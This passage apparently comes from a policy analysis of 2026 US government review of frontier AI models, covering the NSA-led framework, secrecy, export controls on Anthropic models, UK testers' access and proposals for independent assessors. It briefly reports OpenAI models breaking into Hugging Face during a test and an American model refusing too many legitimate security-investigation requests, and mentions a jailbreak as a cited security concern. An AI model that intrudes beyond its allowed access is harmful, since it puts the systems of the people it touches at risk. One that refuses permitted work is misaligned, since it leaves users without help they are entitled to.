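- October: The Information reports a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.
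- November: The Associated Press reports that the centre's officials have received a request to report informally to a White House office. Its sources are two former government officials.

The centre published assessments of Chinese open-weight models after the June instruction, so the Associated Press story carried by ABC News slightly overstates the change when it also reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research. But those assessments give the public the government's account of Chinese models' weaknesses and very little about the American models that most Americans use. Foreign readers could fairly suspect that the centre had become part of a marketing effort, even if its measurements were accurate.

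Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think moving closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. Reuters reports that a White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department prompted the move. This is believable, since some officials thought the June order gave a new group work the centre was already doing, according to Gizmodo's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

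### Reasons for secrecy

The government has said little about why it wants so much secrecy. The Journal linked the June pause to worries that models such as Mythos could help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. A columnist at Semafor argues that knowledge gained from reviews could be valuable for offensive and defensive cyber work, and that a government would want to keep it private anyway.

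These are good reasons to hide a working attack, a list of test questions or an unfixed flaw. A car safety agency can publish its crash tests because they don't teach anyone to cause crashes, but a detailed report on a hacking test might help an attacker.

Those are much weaker reasons to keep the August framework secret, because a spy would gain little from learning how a company applies for review or disputes a decision. Forlini found it unclear whether the White House was protecting national security or avoiding comments from outside experts. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the arrangement can't protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it.

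### Developers outside the room

Some smaller and open-weight developers fear they will lose customers by being left out of the unpublished framework, but Nolan notes that companies trying to catch up will face fewer obstacles if their models need no review. By contrast, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, complains that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of developers, according to TechCentral.ie.

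Which effect is larger depends on how much customers value a review. If government buyers start to prefer reviewed models, the large companies gain an advantage that a small competitor can't easily match. But a small competitor may prefer to avoid a review if it only causes a delay of up to 30 days. No public figures show which is happening. Publishing the rules would help in either case, because a small company could then decide for itself whether to take part.

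### Allies and the June export controls

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came three days after Fable 5's launch and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI (Royal United Services Institute).

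Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. According to an August 2026 letter from five Democratic US senators, the department let a defined group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. The senators say the government first cited an undisclosed security concern and later described it as a narrow jailbreak, meaning a way to get past some of a model's safeguards.

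A security flaw can justify a quick suspension, but a nationality test was a poor way to deal with this one because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy. The order also cut off allied users who were repairing their own systems, without warning or a way to appeal.

The senators argue that such surprises push customers towards Chinese models. As evidence, they mention that the share price of an unnamed Chinese laboratory under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the suspension. If they mean Z.ai, the release of its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June could also explain the rise. Their other example is better. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face had to investigate with a Chinese model because an American one refused too many of its requests.

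Britain's testers faced a different restriction in September. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed another outlet's report, probably Politico's, that the White House had asked the two companies not to give UK AISI new models before release. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), cites Politico as reporting that the companies didn't object. It adds that Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

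The White House wanted time to make sure that US systems were secure before partners got the models, according to Reuters. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House's other reason, "because they're American companies".

The security argument has some merit, since each new tester is another possible source of leaks. But UK AISI had been testing American models since 2023, and its work had led to fixes. If the British agencies still relied on the institute for access to new models, the request would also have ended that access for some of the NSA's closest partners.

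On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The White House and the two companies hadn't commented by then, so the public knows about the request and the reversal only from press reports. The restriction apparently lasted a few weeks at most, but it showed that Britain's early access depends on the goodwill of the White House as well as that of the companies.

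The European Union has a firmer legal basis for access. RUSI points out that a published law lets the EU's AI Office demand information from developers, evaluate their models and bring in independent experts. Developers are reluctant to give the office access because it also regulates them. The EU would also find its legal right hard to use if an American export control barred a company from handing over its model.

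Allies can reduce their dependence by building their own models or by using open-weight ones. RUSI mentions a group of companies, including BAE Systems, that plans a "fully sovereign" British model. Such a model would have to be very good to replace access to American frontier models, because a government needs to test the systems its enemies might steal or copy.

### Independent assessors and published criteria

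The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard for covered models and also decides which models meet it. If the agency makes a mistake, nobody outside it has both the expertise and the access to notice.

It proposes that the Defense Department choose federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Universities and non-profit companies run these centres for the government. Examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Many centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff. They would assess a model or the test itself, and the agencies would keep the final decision, much as they do when approving cloud services.

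These centres are more independent than a commercial testing firm because they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess, but they still rely on their government sponsors. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors most of the centres on the federation's list. One of the centres, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, has long done research for the NSA. Such a centre might catch a technical mistake but hesitate to accuse its sponsor of misusing a model. It would help if the centre also reported to the congressional intelligence committees.

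The extra step would also take time. If an assessor needs ten days of a 30-day review, the agencies have only 20 days left unless they work at the same time as the assessor.

The federation's other proposal is easier to carry out. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A regional power company could then see whether it qualifies for early access, and a rejected company would know what to challenge. The criteria needn't reveal anything about a model or a flaw.

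### What Congress could add

Congress could decide which body holds the access. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Trahan co-sponsors in the House, would place oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. An earlier House bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024, would have given a testing centre at NIST a basis in law. The House science committee approved it, but it never became law.

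The centre's independence would depend more on the details of the law than on legal status alone, since the president can put pressure on an agency that Congress created. A fixed term for the director would make it harder to dismiss them after four days, and a duty to publish would mean that officials needed a legal reason to withhold a report. The centre would also need a much larger budget to hire enough people to carry out its legal duty to test models.

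The five senators want a law that covers restrictions as well as testing. In the meantime, they asked the administration to explain how companies could get notice of a decision, present technical evidence and appeal. They also asked whether outside experts could help with the secret benchmark. An emergency process could still let the government act within hours, provided a review followed soon afterwards.

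A model that helps the NSA search foreign messages could also search Americans' messages, which raises a separate civil liberties problem. In May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Anthropic and the government were finishing a classified contract that would keep the model from being used on Americans' data. Officials said the White House wanted the contract to serve as an example for other companies. Kosiba has promised that people will always check the NSA's use of AI against surveillance law.

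Both protections are hard for outsiders to verify, and a later contract could drop the limit. Civil liberties groups such as the ACLU have long wanted officials to get a warrant before searching foreign-intelligence databases for Americans' messages. A legal warrant requirement would apply no matter which company's model the agency used. It also wouldn't depend on private negotiations, where a company that wants government business has a reason to give way.

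### Who influences whom

Close ties could give companies influence over the people who oversee them. *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) cites a June Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to help it use Mythos. Agency staff who rely on a developer's engineers for daily work may find it awkward to declare that developer's next model dangerous. They may also come to see problems as those engineers do and overestimate the risk of a competitor's unfamiliar model.

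Companies can also gain from the relationship without asking for favours. RUSI suggests that early-access status could help a developer win contracts and keep competitors out. OpenAI has requested a better-funded testing centre, which would serve the public but also strengthen an office that already knows OpenAI's products well.

RUSI is more worried about the government's influence over companies. Without a common standard for access, each company negotiates alone, and the government can shape what that company sells. The events of 2026 strongly support this view and make it unlikely that the industry controls its overseers. Officials removed Anthropic's models from the market in June, and *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes an administration that dictates which companies can use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

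AI companies and the government can each influence the other. The companies got the order's review period cut from 90 days to 30, and weeks later one of them, Anthropic, lost its best models overnight. Anthropic and the Commerce Department then negotiated the models' return in private. In such talks, a company's treatment can depend on its relations with a few officials. Published rules and an outside assessor would make it harder for companies to win special treatment and for officials to punish companies they dislike.
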